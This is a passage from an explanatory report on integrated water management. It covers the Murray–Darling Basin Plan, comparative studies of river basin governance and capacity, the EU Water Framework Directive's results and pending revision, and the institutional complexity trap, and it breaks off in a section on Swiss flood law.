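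The plan took effect in 2012. It committed governments to recover 2,750 gigalitres (billion litres) of water a year for the environment, roughly a 20% cut in consumption, and then another 450, according to *Murray–Darling Basin Plan* (2023), a review by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. Governments later lowered the main target in exchange for offset projects, mostly engineering works meant to give wetlands the same benefit with less water.

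| Part of the plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Main target, after the reduction for offsets | More than 99% recovered |
| Offset projects | 265 gigalitres short, on the Authority's draft assessment |
| Additional 450 gigalitres, first due in 2024 and now by December 2027 | More than 400 expected by the end of 2026 |

The first figure comes from Country News' *Basin plan faces funding and climate challenges*, a report on a meeting of the basin's ministers, and the second from Beef Central's *Victorian Farmers call for Govt to rule out further water buybacks* (2026). The additional target had looked hopeless in 2022, when governments had delivered only 2.6 of the 450 gigalitres, according to The Conversation's *The Murray Darling Basin Plan has delivered little to our precious rivers* (2022). The federal government has since bought water rights from willing irrigators as well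 as relying on efficiency projects. It plans to buy about 45 gigalitres more to meet the target, according to Kelly's *Cotton Australia sounds alarm over 45 GL water buyback* (2026).

Federal money has achieved most where the government could simply buy water, and least where it needed the states to build something. In a dispute reported in *'Enough's enough'* (Crosby, 2026), the opposition's water spokesman says that 14 offset projects have been cancelled and that the minister won't rule out buying more water to cover the shortfall.

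Irrigators sell their water voluntarily and are paid for it, but the contractors and shops that depended on their farms are not. Cotton Australia, the growers' organisation, estimates that a million litres of water grows about A$1,000 worth of cotton. If all 45 gigalitres would otherwise have gone to cotton, the towns would lose A$45 million of production a year. That is an upper limit, since some of the water would have grown less valuable crops or gone unused. The government has added A$50 million to a support programme for affected communities.

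The river has improved less than the volume of recovered water might suggest. About 28% of the water that farms, towns and industry once took now goes to the environment, counting recoveries from before the plan. The University of Melbourne's *The Murray–Darling Basin Plan Evaluation is out* (2025) describes the Authority's own evaluation as mixed, with decline stopped at many sites but no sustained recovery of ecosystems across the basin.

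One reason is that owning water is not enough to get it onto a wetland. River managers often can't release a large enough flow without flooding private land or low bridges. The Productivity Commission (2023) said that removing these constraints was critical and that the federal government should take more responsibility for the whole plan. Farm groups go further and argue that the basin needs better management more than it needs extra water. They have an interest in saying so, but the evaluation partly supports them.

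Accountability has moved upwards along with planning power. Meijerink and Huitema found that the Authority became more answerable to the federal government and less to the states, and that this top-down approach somewhat reduced its local legitimacy. A South Australian royal commission found that the Authority had acted unlawfully when it ignored climate projections, SBS reported in *Royal commission finds Murray-Darling Basin Authority 'acted unlawfully'*. South Australia is downstream and had reasons to want a stricter plan, but that doesn't make the legal finding wrong.

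The Authority is carrying out the first review of the Basin Plan, and the federal minister will decide what to do with its recommendations. A separate independent review of the Water Act published its interim report on 5 November 2026, and its final report is due in February (New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026)). The purchases have recently recovered more water than any other method, but they may stop if the government changes, because the federal opposition's policy is to end them.

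Frequent redesign is a problem in itself because it ends organisations before anyone can tell whether they work. Researchers on the Australian case doubted that the old commission had had enough time to work. In Mongolia, an informant said the government stopped four basin councils when they had only just begun working very well. Portugal switched between two rival designs as governments changed. Some of these bodies might have failed even with more time.

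### Where does a basin end?

Officials had to decide where to draw basin boundaries, and water was only one of the reasons for their choices. The experts who met in Dublin in 1992 had chosen the basin as the planning unit partly because its boundaries seem natural.

Groundwater causes the first difficulty, because an aquifer can extend beneath several rivers or feed a river on the other side of a hill. This made it harder to draw boundaries for the Erftverband and for the Western Bug organisation in Ukraine. The Gobi Desert in southern Mongolia has no surface water, and planners knew too little about the aquifers to map them, so they used provincial boundaries instead.

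Economic and political considerations shaped other basin boundaries. Mongolia gave some economically important rivers their own basin organisations even though the rivers belonged to larger catchments. In Afghanistan the founders split sub-basins that seemed too big or too varied. They also considered how far members would have to travel, how many council seats there would be and how much each body could collect in fees.

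Fees mattered even more in South Africa, where the government increasingly set boundaries so that each area could pay for its own agency. A board, an office and a team of inspectors cost nearly as much for a few hundred paying users as for a few thousand. Merging 19 planned agencies into six spreads those costs over more users but puts each agency farther from them. The Vaal-Orange agency covers parts of five provinces, and a small farmer may find its meetings almost as hard to reach as the national department's.

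Meijerink and Huitema expected governments to fight over basin boundaries but found little open conflict. People were mostly pragmatic about the boundaries and fought over the organisation's powers instead. They suggest that the boundary in the Mackenzie basin may have caused no trouble partly because the board had so little influence. Boundaries matter more when the organisation can charge fees or refuse a licence.

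Even when everyone accepts a boundary, some coordination still has to happen across it. Portugal's river basin districts improved coordination within each basin, but national coordination between basins got worse. The national government began to take back control partly for this reason and partly to save money.

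## Do places with more integrated water management have better water?

Case studies of river basin organisations are only weak evidence on whether integration leads to better water. Researchers who compared larger numbers of countries, published cases and river basins found that places with more integrated management tend to treat more of their waste water and run their water systems better. The evidence that their rivers and lakes are healthier is much weaker.

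### 124 countries compared

Bilalova and colleagues ran the first worldwide statistical test in 2023. They checked whether countries with higher 2020 scores on indicator 6.5.1, the scale on which governments rate their own IWRM, did better on seven measures of water. The data covered 124 countries for most measures, 112 for treated waste water and 85 for ambient water quality (the condition of rivers, lakes and groundwater).

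Countries that scored higher on integrated management did better on most of the measures. But they also tend to be richer and better governed, and a rich country can afford sewage works with or without integrated management. Researchers use regression analysis to separate these influences. Suppose, in an invented example of 80 countries, that only income affects sewage treatment and IWRM has no effect.

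| | High IWRM score | Low IWRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 30 countries, each treating 80% of waste water | 10 countries, each treating 80% |
| Poor countries | 10 countries, each treating 30% | 30 countries, each treating 30% |

The 40 high scorers treat 67.5% of their waste water on average, and the 40 low scorers treat 42.5%. This 25-point gap comes entirely from income, because most high scorers are rich. It disappears if we compare rich countries only with rich ones and poor only with poor. This like-for-like comparison is called controlling for income, and a regression can do it for several influences at once. The link remains after controlling for income if high scorers still do better than low scorers with the same income.

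Bilalova and colleagues used 14 control variables, including income, corruption, political stability, population density, rainfall and forest cover. They added them one at a time, then included all the significant ones together.

| Measure | Countries with higher IWRM scores have | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Treated waste water | More | The link remains |
| Basic sanitation | More | Disappears with income or government effectiveness |
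| Water-use efficiency (economic output per unit of water) | More | Mostly disappears with income |
| Trophic state (nutrients and algae in lakes) | Healthier lakes | Disappears with rainfall or temperature |
| Water stress (share of available fresh water withdrawn) | More stress | Disappears with rainfall or temperature |
| Ambient water quality | No difference | |
| Turbidity (cloudiness of lakes) | No difference | |

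The link with waste water treatment is fairly strong. Among countries with equally good regulation, those that score one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher on IWRM's management instruments treat more waste water, on average by about a third of a standard deviation. The quality of regulation mattered more, at about half a standard deviation. Together, the two explained 61% of the variation in waste water treatment among countries.

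The results for the score's four dimensions suggest a possible explanation. With all the significant controls included, higher scores for institutions, management instruments and financing were still associated with more treated waste water, but higher scores for policies, laws and plans were not. Financing was also the only dimension still associated with water-use efficiency, and governments rate themselves lowest on it, with a global average of 46 in 2020.

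The remaining link between financing and efficiency may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that money matters more than laws. The researchers tested five scores (the total and its four dimensions) against seven measures, which makes 35 pairings. A pairing with no real link still passes the usual significance test about one time in twenty, so one or two of the 35 could pass by luck. The waste water result is harder to dismiss, because it held for the total score and three of the four dimensions.

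However, this is weak evidence for integration itself. A city utility or a single ministry can build sewage works largely on its own once it has the money. A high IWRM score may reflect how seriously a government takes water administration, whether or not its ministries work together.

### Why the missing links prove little

The lack of any link between IWRM and water quality is probably weak evidence against IWRM, because nothing else predicted water quality either. Neither income, government effectiveness nor rainfall had a significant link with water quality or turbidity. It's hard to believe that none of these matters, so the data are probably too rough to show much.

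Water quality also responds slowly to better management. Bilalova and colleagues note that some pollutants clear within months, but excess phosphorus can take decades, and sediment or polluted groundwater even longer. A country that passed a good water law in 2010 could still have had polluted lakes in 2020. The study compared countries at roughly one point in time, so it could not account for this delay.

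Countries with higher IWRM scores had more water stress, meaning they withdrew more of their available water, the opposite of what IWRM's supporters would hope for. The researchers suspect reverse causation, because a country running short of water has more reason to manage it carefully. Reverse causation could also hide benefits elsewhere. If governments reform mainly where the water is bad, reformed countries may look no better than the rest even when the reforms help.

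Controlling for government effectiveness can also hide some of the benefit of IWRM. A government whose ministries coordinate well will probably be rated as effective, and coordination may be part of what makes it effective. So estimates without controls probably overstate the effect of IWRM, and those with controls may understate it.

Bilalova and colleagues accept that self-grading raises doubts about how objective and comparable the score is. Three of the six researchers worked for the Global Water Partnership, which exists to promote IWRM, and a fourth worked for the UN Environment Programme. They declared these interests. A Partnership support programme has also helped 72 countries complete the survey.

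The researchers deserve credit for publishing so many links that disappeared. But their summary describes IWRM as "mainly associated with the good status" of the indicators, which is generous because only the waste water link clearly remained.

### Looking for combinations that work

A regression estimates the average effect of each influence, but a reform may need several things at once. In *Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts*, Bilalova, Jager and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations that work. They compared 41 published cases from five continents, 20 of them about farmers overusing groundwater and 21 about polluted rivers and lakes. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, suits a number of cases that is too large to discuss one by one and too small for most statistics. It works as follows:

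1. The researchers choose conditions that might matter and score every case on each one, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). A score above 0.5 means that the condition is more present than absent.
2. They group the cases that share the same combination of conditions. This study had seven conditions, which allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The 41 cases fell into only 21 of them.
3. They check how the cases in each combination turned out. If nearly all of them succeeded, the combination counts as sufficient for success.
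4. They drop conditions that make no difference. If cases with good funding and coordination succeeded both with and without public participation, participation drops out.
5. Separately, they check whether any condition is necessary, meaning that success hardly ever occurs without it. By convention, at least 90% of successes should have it.

One of the seven conditions was the type of problem. The other six described how people governed the water:

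- Capacity is the money, staff, skills and knowledge to carry out policy.
- Fit means that the reach, timing and tasks of institutions match the problem.
- Interplay is coordination, both across sectors and between levels of government.
- Decentralisation means that lower levels of government hold the power to decide.
- Participation gives people outside government a share in decisions.
- Adaptiveness means that officials revise decisions as they learn, and use both scientific and local knowledge.

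Three combinations went with success.

| Route | Type of problem | What the successful cases had | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Pollution | Capacity, with little decentralisation | 2 |
| Participatory | Pollution | Capacity, participation and adaptiveness | 7 |
| Coordinated | Pollution or groundwater | Capacity, fit, interplay, decentralisation and adaptiveness | 9 |

Four pollution cases took both the participatory and the coordinated route, so the table covers 14 different cases. The paper gives the number of successes as 18 in one passage and 17 in another. The correct figure is 17, because the appendix lists 17 successes case by case. Three of the 17 followed none of the routes.

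Canada's federal government and Quebec, which shared authority over the St Lawrence River, took a participatory approach to managing it. Industry, towns and farms all polluted the river. The governments' joint plan ran in phases, with money and technical help for local communities as well as for officials, and each phase built on what people had learned in the one before.

Tuppal Creek, a stream in Australia's Murray-Darling basin that flows only part of the time, is a good example of the coordinated route. Local landholders and the catchment authority started a project to manage releases of water into the creek, and adjusted their goals as results came in. Coordination evidently worked there, even though the basin's states and the federal government were still struggling to agree.

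### The finding on capacity

Capacity is the only condition that appears in all three routes to success. It was present in 15 of the 17 successes, or 88% (the researchers' main text gives 0.89). That is just under the usual threshold for a necessary condition, though the researchers conclude that capacity can count as one. "Nearly necessary" would be fairer, since a river restoration in Incheon, South Korea, and a regional water supplier in Tampa Bay, Florida, both succeeded with low capacity scores.

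Decentralisation was present in 15 of the 17 successes too, but also in 15 of the 24 failures, so it does little to distinguish the two groups. By contrast, only three of the failures had capacity.

The published scores also make it possible to count how capacity and interplay worked together.

| | Strong capacity | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Strong interplay | 11 of 12 succeeded | 2 of 4 succeeded |
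| Weak interplay | 4 of 6 succeeded | 0 of 19 succeeded |

Every case with neither capacity nor interplay failed, and nearly every case with both succeeded. It is much harder to say which matters more, because only ten cases had one without the other. Four of the six with capacity alone succeeded, as did two of the four with interplay alone. A different outcome in any one of those ten cases would change the comparison.

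Capacity seems to help more with pollution than with overuse of groundwater. All nine pollution cases with strong capacity succeeded, including several where the institutions fitted the problem badly. Six of the nine groundwater cases with strong capacity succeeded. The three that failed, the Upper Guadiana in Spain, the Conchos in Mexico and Canterbury in New Zealand, all had poor fit. A plausible reason for the difference is that much pollution comes from a few pipes, which a well-funded government can find and deal with, while groundwater is pumped from thousands of private wells, and someone has to organise their owners.

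### Two centralised successes

The study's centralised route is the part most relevant to whether one strong authority can manage water well. It includes Singapore and the Atoyac sub-basin in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. In Tlaxcala, a hierarchical government with enough money and little municipal involvement raised the share of waste water that was treated.

The same sub-basin appears a second time in the study as a failure, with decentralised power, weak capacity and identical scores on all the other conditions. This is as close to a controlled comparison as the study gets, but capacity and decentralisation changed together, so we can't tell whether the success came from central control or from stronger capacity.

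Nine other centralised cases all lacked capacity and failed. Among the decentralised cases, 13 of the 16 with capacity succeeded, but only 2 of the 14 without it did. Capacity made a large difference under both arrangements. Two centralised successes are too few to compare with the 13 decentralised successes that had capacity, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either arrangement.

The evidence for the centralised route is even thinner than two cases suggest. Centralised pollution cases with capacity can still vary in fit, interplay, participation and adaptiveness, which makes 16 possible combinations. Real cases exist for only two of these, and the researchers assumed success for the other 14 because theory suggests that adding any of these conditions should help. This is an accepted step in the method, and they report that without it the general route splits into two separate combinations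 of conditions, each describing a single place.

### Who decided what counted as success

The 41 cases came from a larger review in *Toward Sustainable Water Governance* (Bilalova, Newig and Villamayor-Tomas, 2025), which coded 223 cases from 165 journal articles. The original authors presented 94 of the cases as successes, 72 as failures, and the rest as mixed or neutral. Integrated water management was the most common approach, with 52 cases, and most of the reported results were good.

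Only 18% of the 223 cases had detailed data on what happened to the water. For the others, "success" rests largely on the judgement of whoever wrote the article. Researchers also prefer to publish clear results and tend to find what they expect. Most articles didn't name the approach a case represented, so the reviewers often had to work it out. Only one of the 165 articles used an experiment.

The comparison of 41 cases has the same weaknesses. Bilalova and colleagues chose the best-documented cases for each problem and filled gaps in 31 of them with expert surveys or further reading. Moving the cut-off points left 93% of the typical cases in place, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact thresholds. But this test can't correct biased descriptions of the cases. An author who admires a reform may well describe its funding and coordination as good, and one who is explaining a failure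 will look for what was missing.

Capacity is especially vulnerable to this because the study defines it as having the resources to implement policies effectively. Someone who knows that a policy failed may infer that the resources were inadequate. Part of the link between capacity and success could therefore come from the definition.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another. The comparison of countries, the review and the comparison of cases all come from one doctoral dissertation, Bilalova (2024), *Toward sustainable water governance*. One of its three reviewers was Claudia Pahl-Wostl, who led the most important earlier comparison of river basins. That comparison is also among the 165 articles, as is the study of eleven basin organisations by Meijerink and Huitema. Agreement among these works is therefore less convincing than agreement among teams with separate evidence.

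### Spread power, with coordination

In *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity*, Pahl-Wostl, Lebel and colleagues (2012) compared 29 river basins in rich and poor countries. They assessed each basin's governance system, its performance, and the environmental and social conditions it worked under. Across very different settings, basins performed better when several centres shared power and coordinated effectively, an arrangement called polycentric governance that Elinor Ostrom defended. Polycentric governance was also closely related to a basin's ability to respond to climate change. The legal framework mattered less, and its influence varied from place to place.

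The finding depends on authority being both dispersed and coordinated. Ministries that share power but ignore one another also have dispersed authority, and that is the fragmentation IWRM was meant to fix. So the result favours integration in the sense of coordination, without requiring ministries to merge. Pahl-Wostl and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and a sample of 29 basins can't rule out that some other feature of the well-run ones explains their performance.

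Coordination among equals may also need the backing of someone with authority. Researchers studying Germany, Mongolia, South Africa and Spain found that orders from above, markets and voluntary networks could not coordinate water with other sectors on their own. Agencies worked together best where these methods reinforced one another, and orders from above remained important to varying degrees even after reforms meant to promote integration.

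In *A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance*, Knieper and Pahl-Wostl (2016) applied qualitative comparative analysis to the same international data, adding figures on income, corruption, climate and pressure from human use. They found that polycentric governance, high income and low corruption were together sufficient for good water management.

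This claim is narrower than the one from 2012. It leaves open whether polycentric governance would work in a poor country with corrupt officials. High income and low corruption also look much like components of capacity, so the result fits the pattern in the 41 cases.

### Good rivers in badly governed places

According to Knieper and Pahl-Wostl, the 29 basins had shown no clear link between governance and the state of the environment. Several rivers in fairly good condition were in poorly governed areas, and a separate assessment of rivers that cross national borders found the same pattern. In their own analysis, the state of a river seemed to depend mainly on how heavily people used it.

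This can happen even if governance works. Suppose two rivers are the same size. The first has 100,000 people in its basin, who treat none of their sewage. The second has 10 million, whose treatment plants remove 95% of the pollution, so the river receives as much as 500,000 people would produce untreated. The second river is five times as polluted as the first, but without treatment it would be twenty times as polluted as it is.

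Comparing the two rivers would therefore make neglect look more effective than governance. It is fair to say that the condition of rivers depends mainly on human pressure, but that doesn't mean governance achieves little. To measure its effect, researchers need to know what condition the same river would have been in without it.

Knieper and Pahl-Wostl conclude that societies should reduce the pressure on rivers instead of concentrating on its effects. Much of that pressure comes from farming, industry and urban growth, which water authorities usually don't control. If they are right, coordination matters most with ministries whose main business isn't water, and it is probably also hardest to get from them.

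### How researchers could test for cause

None of these comparisons establishes that integration or capacity causes better water. Capacity could be partly a result of success, since people are more willing to pay for a water authority that has already solved a problem for them. National wealth could also produce both capacity and better water. The comparison of countries controlled for wealth directly, but the comparison of 41 cases did not.

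Policymakers can tolerate some uncertainty about cause. No case that lacked both capacity and coordination succeeded, so a government that creates a coordinating body without money or staff is unlikely to succeed. The evidence doesn't show whether an extra million would do more good spent on inspectors or on coordination. It also doesn't support replacing several coordinated authorities with a single one.

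Researchers would learn more by following the same places over time. South Africa had only two working catchment agencies until 2024, so researchers could compare the areas that had an agency with those still waiting for one. The government didn't choose at random which areas got agencies first, but they could check whether rivers in both groups were changing in similar ways before the agencies started work.

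In 2023, Bilalova and colleagues lacked repeated worldwide data for most of their measures, but most countries have now reported their IWRM scores in three rounds. Where water has also been measured repeatedly, researchers could test whether the countries whose scores rose most later saw the largest improvements in their water. Comparing each country with its own past would remove the influence of fixed differences such as geography. But governments grade themselves, so a score could still rise because a government graded more generously.

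## What has Europe's river basin law achieved since 2000?

Since 2000, the European Union's Water Framework Directive has required every member state to manage water by river basin. It is probably the largest binding trial of integrated water management. Governments have now reported results under three rounds of plans, which lets researchers follow the same places over time. The share of Europe's rivers and lakes in good condition barely changed in the latest round, although this is weaker evidence against the directive than it seems.

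### How the Directive works

The Directive sets a target that binds governments and leaves them to choose the means. The European Commission's *EU Overview* (2025) describes a process that repeats every six years:

1. Each state divides its territory into river basin districts, made up of one or more neighbouring basins, and names the authorities responsible for them.
2. The authorities assess every "water body", such as a stretch of river, a lake or an aquifer, and the pressures on it.
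3. They publish a river basin management plan with a programme of measures, after consulting the public. The plans so far cover 2009–2015, 2016–2021 and 2022–2027.
4. The Commission reviews the plans and can start legal proceedings against a state that breaks the rules.

The target is "good status" for all waters. A river or lake needs both good ecological status, which depends mainly on its plants and animals and their living conditions, and good chemical status, which means listed pollutants stay below set limits. Groundwater needs good chemical status and enough water. Artificial or heavily modified waters, such as canals, have a more lenient ecological target called "good potential".

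The Directive originally required states to meet its objectives by 2015. They can extend the deadline to 2027 if meeting it would be technically infeasible, disproportionately expensive or impossible under natural conditions. More than half of Europe's water bodies now have some exemption from the objectives.

The Directive doesn't fix the number of authorities. Estonia went from three authorities to nine between the second and third plans, while Germany cut its number to one per district, or ten in total. All ten German plans then came out on time, and the Commission thinks the change may be one reason. A separate directive covers floods, and only Croatia and Latvia have fully merged their flood plans with their river plans. Slovakia had combined the two but separated them again because its flood maps were not ready in time.

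### Did anything improve?

The European Commission's latest review, *Implementation of the Water Framework Directive* (2025), compares the same 20 member states in two rounds of plans.

| Share of water bodies in good status | Second plans (data to 2015) | Third plans (data to 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface water, ecological status or potential | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Surface water, chemical status | 33.5% | 26.8% |
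| Groundwater, chemical status | 82.2% | 86% |
| Groundwater, quantity | 92.4% | 95% |

The 20 states have about 97,000 surface water bodies, so the ecological gain of 0.4 percentage points equals about 390 of them. The Commission left out Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Malta, Portugal and Slovenia because they had not submitted their river plans by September 2023, eighteen months after the legal deadline.

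A gain that small can disappear when the set of countries changes. The European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters in Europe* uses later reports from 25 states, without Finland and Hungary, and puts the figure at 39.6%. The same 25 states had 40.5% in the previous round, so on this count ecological status got slightly worse. Adding Norway, which has many healthy rivers, raises the latest figure to 47%, a much larger change than the one over six years of plans. Overall, ecological status seems to have stayed flat.

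Most of the fall in chemical status does not reflect a fall in water quality. Lithuania had the largest drop, 98.7%, but it now classes 94.6% of its surface waters as "unknown", so it can't have found more than 5.4% of them to be polluted. Across the 20 states, most failures come from a few pollutants that stay in the environment for a very long time, including mercury and a family of flame retardants. Without them, 81% of surface waters would have good chemical status, roughly the same as in the previous round, so there has still been no progress on the other pollutants.

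Reported groundwater conditions improved, but many states don't check whether enough groundwater is left for the wetlands and rivers that depend on it. The data also stop in 2021, before several very dry years.

### One bad mark is enough

Under the Directive's "one out, all out" rule, a water body has good status only if every element officials assess is rated at least good. A river could therefore improve on four of five measures and still not have good status because the fifth is below good.

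| Measure | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Moderate | Good |
| Insects and other small animals | Moderate | Good |
| Water plants | Moderate | Good |
| Algae | Moderate | Good |
| Nutrients | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Overall** | **Moderate (fails)** | **Moderate (fails)** |

A river that improves on several measures but still fails one counts as a failure, just like a river where nothing improved. The rule makes sense because a good average doesn't help fish if one pollutant is poisoning them. It also stops governments from making up for a difficult problem by solving several easy ones. But it makes the overall share of waters that pass a poor measure of progress. The European Commission reports that small animals are doing better in both rivers and lakes, and that plants and algae have improved in lakes, while the overall share has hardly changed.

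The rule also makes better monitoring look like a decline in water quality. Suppose a river has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent measures. Its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If officials add a sixth measure with the same 90% chance, the probability of passing them all falls to 0.9⁶, or 53%, although the water is the same. The chance of passing each measure would have to rise to nearly 92% to bring the total back to 59%. In real rivers the measures tend to move together, so the drop is smaller.

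Between the two rounds, states monitored more substances and places, some limits became stricter, and some states redrew their water bodies. If a country has 100 water bodies, of which 40 are good, and splits ten of the bad ones in two, the share that are good falls from 40% to 36% without any change in the water.

The Commission suggests that better knowledge may largely explain the steep falls in ecological status in Poland, Lithuania, Slovakia, Czechia, Croatia and Estonia. That is plausible, but the Commission is defending the record of its own law and has not recalculated the ecological results with the old methods. It also lists rising pressures and inadequate measures as possible reasons for the lack of progress.

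### No Europe without the Directive

Even perfect measurements of Europe's waters couldn't show what the Directive achieved, because all member states had to follow it and there are no similar countries without it to compare them with. Keeping the share of waters in good ecological status at 39.5% was a real achievement if it would otherwise have fallen to 35%, but the Directive made almost no difference if the share would have stayed at 39% anyway. Warmer water and growing demand would probably have caused some decline without the Directive, but nobody knows how much.

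The seven late states can't serve as a comparison group, because a government that can't finish its plan on time probably has other administrative weaknesses, which could affect its rivers whether or not the plan helps.

The Commission describes relative success with pollution from single points, such as sewage pipes, and much less success with pollution that runs off fields or with damaged habitats. This fits the comparison of countries, in which waste water treatment was the measure most firmly linked to integrated management.

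Water authorities have much less control over most other pressures than over sewage. Pollution from the air, much of it from burning fuel, affects 59% of surface water bodies. Physical changes for irrigation, drainage, hydropower, flood protection, shipping or drinking water affect 57%. Farm pollution affects 32%, and urban waste water affects 14%. Energy, transport and farming ministries make many of the decisions behind the largest pressures. The Commission judges that water authorities still coordinate too little with other sectors, particularly farming and energy.

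### Drip irrigation in Spain

Spain set up its first river basin authority in 1926, so it should have been one of the easier places for the Directive to work. The difficulty there was farming, which accounts for between 70% and 88% of water demand in the Guadalquivir, the Júcar and the Mediterranean basins of Andalusia. *Polycentric Water Governance in Spain* (Schütze, 2023) compares these three river basin districts from 2009 to 2019, using interviews and policy documents.

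Governments, the EU and farmers invested about €3,815 million in more efficient irrigation in Spain between 2000 and 2010, mainly to save water. Yet water consumption rose in several basins.

| | Taken from the river | Used by crops | Flows back | Net loss to the river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open channels | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Drip irrigation, same water right | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Drip irrigation, right cut to 60 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 54 |

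Water that leaks from an old channel is lost to the farmer, but much of it returns to the river, where someone downstream can use it. Drip irrigation delivers more of the water to the roots. If the farmer keeps the same water right, they can irrigate more land or grow crops that need more water, so less flows back. The river gains only if someone also cuts the right. In this example, the right would have to fall below about 67, the level at which the crops use as much water as they did before.

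The Spanish plans therefore combined the subsidies with cuts in water rights. Regional farm departments ran the subsidies, and river basin authorities managed the rights. The departments went ahead with the subsidies, but in most cases nobody made the cuts. The basin authorities had no legal power to order the departments to act. In the Guadalquivir basin, the authority's plan included measures, written on behalf of Andalusia's regional government, that were arguably beyond that government's capacity.

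Officials in the Guadalquivir and the Júcar exchanged the relevant information and then failed to use it, so a lack of information doesn't explain the missing cuts. One interviewee told Schütze that they "stored reports in their desks". Schütze concludes that the officials seem to have chosen not to act. The cuts also stalled in the Mediterranean basins, where the regional government of Andalusia both wrote the river basin plan and ran farm policy, so having both mandates under one government was evidently not enough.

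A likely reason is that subsidies please farmers and water cuts anger them. Irrigators have long had seats on the basin authorities' decision-making bodies, so officials would have had to take water from people they worked with. Three districts in one country are too few to show how common this is, but the Commission's complaints about farming across the EU suggest that it also happens outside Spain.

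### Measures without money

Governments left many of the measures in their second plans undone. According to the European Commission, the main obstacle was insufficient funding (86%), followed by unexpected delays (81%), missing national rules or mechanisms (70%) and governance problems (57%).

Lack of money is also the least embarrassing explanation a government can give, so governments may exaggerate its importance relative to governance problems. The plans give some reason to suspect this, since many omit the cost of the measures or the source of the money, and few calculate how far farmers would have to cut fertiliser for the water to recover. Without that calculation, a government can't know what the cut would cost. The funding shortage is probably real, since studies of other basins also found that success depended on capacity, but some of it results from poor planning.

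### New pollutants and a reopened law

Most member states don't expect all their waters to reach good status by 2027. The Commission first responded by pushing for better use of the existing law. When it presented its Water Resilience Strategy in June 2025, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall said there would be no new legislation, according to Water News Europe's *Revision Water Framework Directive*. In November 2025 the Commission began talks with individual states on carrying out the law, and in October 2026 Germany became the first to finish its talks, as The Brussels Times' *EU and Germany pledge stronger controls on pollution, water scarcity amid crises* (2026) reports.

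The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026), in force since May, adds more of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, as well as some medicines and pesticides, to the lists of pollutants. It keeps the "one out, all out" rule but provides for indicators that will show progress on each element separately, so progress on fish in the example river would be visible even if the river's overall rating did not improve.

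The new law also defines deterioration as a drop of one class in any single element, even if the water body's overall class stays the same. A government can therefore be in breach when one element gets worse, even though improving one element doesn't lift a river into good status. The law adds exceptions for building projects whose effects fade within one to three years, and for moving polluted water or sediment without adding to the pollution.

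Comparing the next plans with the current ones will be even harder. Pollutants that matter only in particular basins currently count towards ecological status, and the new law moves them to chemical status. That could make ecological results look better and chemical results look worse even if the water itself has not changed.

A more fundamental revision may follow. In December 2025, in a plan to secure critical raw materials for industry, the Commission announced that it would "review and revise" the Water Framework Directive itself by mid-2026 (quoted by the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups; EEB 2026). Mining companies complain that the water rules delay their permits. The pressure to reopen the law therefore came from industrial policy. The Commission's own 2019 evaluation, by contrast, had found the Directive broadly fit for purpose and attributed slow progress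 partly to too little money and too little consideration of water in sectoral laws.

Five environmental groups complained to the European Ombudsman in September 2026 that the Commission had announced the revision without enough evidence or consultation. They note that the Commission found the existing law flexible enough in its May guidance on mining permits (Wetlands International Europe, *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was consulting openly and still assessing the responses (Reuters, *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws*, 2026). The Commission appears not to have published a proposal by early December.

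Water News Europe's *WFD revision* (2026) reproduces a list of changes industry wants, compiled by Living Rivers Europe, a coalition that opposes weakening the law. They include postponing the 2027 deadline and changing the "one out, all out" rule. If rivers had to pass only four of the five measures, the river in the example would reach good status immediately, even though its nutrient levels had not changed.

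## Why can integration reforms create new fragmentation?

Governments adopted integrated water management to overcome fragmentation, but some of their reforms have added to it. Governments can pass laws faster than officials can coordinate them, or create new bodies without replacing old ones. A new boundary can bring water users together but cut them off from farming and energy policy. Governments can also adopt a reform in name only. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

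### The institutional complexity trap

Political scientists call the set of policies that regulate one resource or problem a "regime". They sort regimes into four types based on extent, which is the number of issues the policies regulate, and coherence, which is how well the policies work together.

| | Low coherence | High coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Low extent | Non-existent: the state does not yet regulate the resource | Simple: a few separate issues with clear rules |
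| High extent | Complex: many rules that officials coordinate poorly | Integrated: all the issues, with rules that support one another |

Reformers usually try to reach the integrated type by regulating more issues, but Bolognesi and Nahrath (2020) explain in *Environmental Governance Dynamics* why this can fail. They treat integration as extent multiplied by coherence, so a government that regulates twice as many issues is no more integrated if coherence falls by half. Coherence tends to fall because a new policy can clash with any rule already in force, including private property rights. In Switzerland, for example, land-use planning can contradict the legal guarantee of land ownership. Resolving each clash takes time and money.

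Suppose every new policy brings 10 units of benefit but does 1 unit of harm for each existing policy, because it conflicts with all of them.

| Policies in force | Net gain from the latest policy | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 45 |
| 11 | 0 | 55 |
| 16 | −5 | 40 |
| 21 | −10 | 0 |

The eleventh policy adds no net benefit and later ones do net harm, although each would be worthwhile on its own. Bolognesi and Nahrath use the term "institutional complexity trap" for the stage at which the clashes cancel out the benefit of new policies. They found support for the idea in six European water systems, which they traced from 1750 to 2004.

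If officials in the example settled half the clashes in advance, the gain would reach zero at the twenty-first policy instead of the eleventh. Coordination would only delay the trap, but repealing an old policy for each new one would avoid it. In practice, each policy clashes with only some of the others, so the trap may come much later or never.

### 169 years of Swiss flood law

The most detailed test of the idea covers Swiss flood policy from 1848, when the federal state was founded, to 2017. Floods are a suitable subject because a wall in one village can push water towards the next, and insurance terms affect what people build near rivers. The researchers measured extent and coherence separately:

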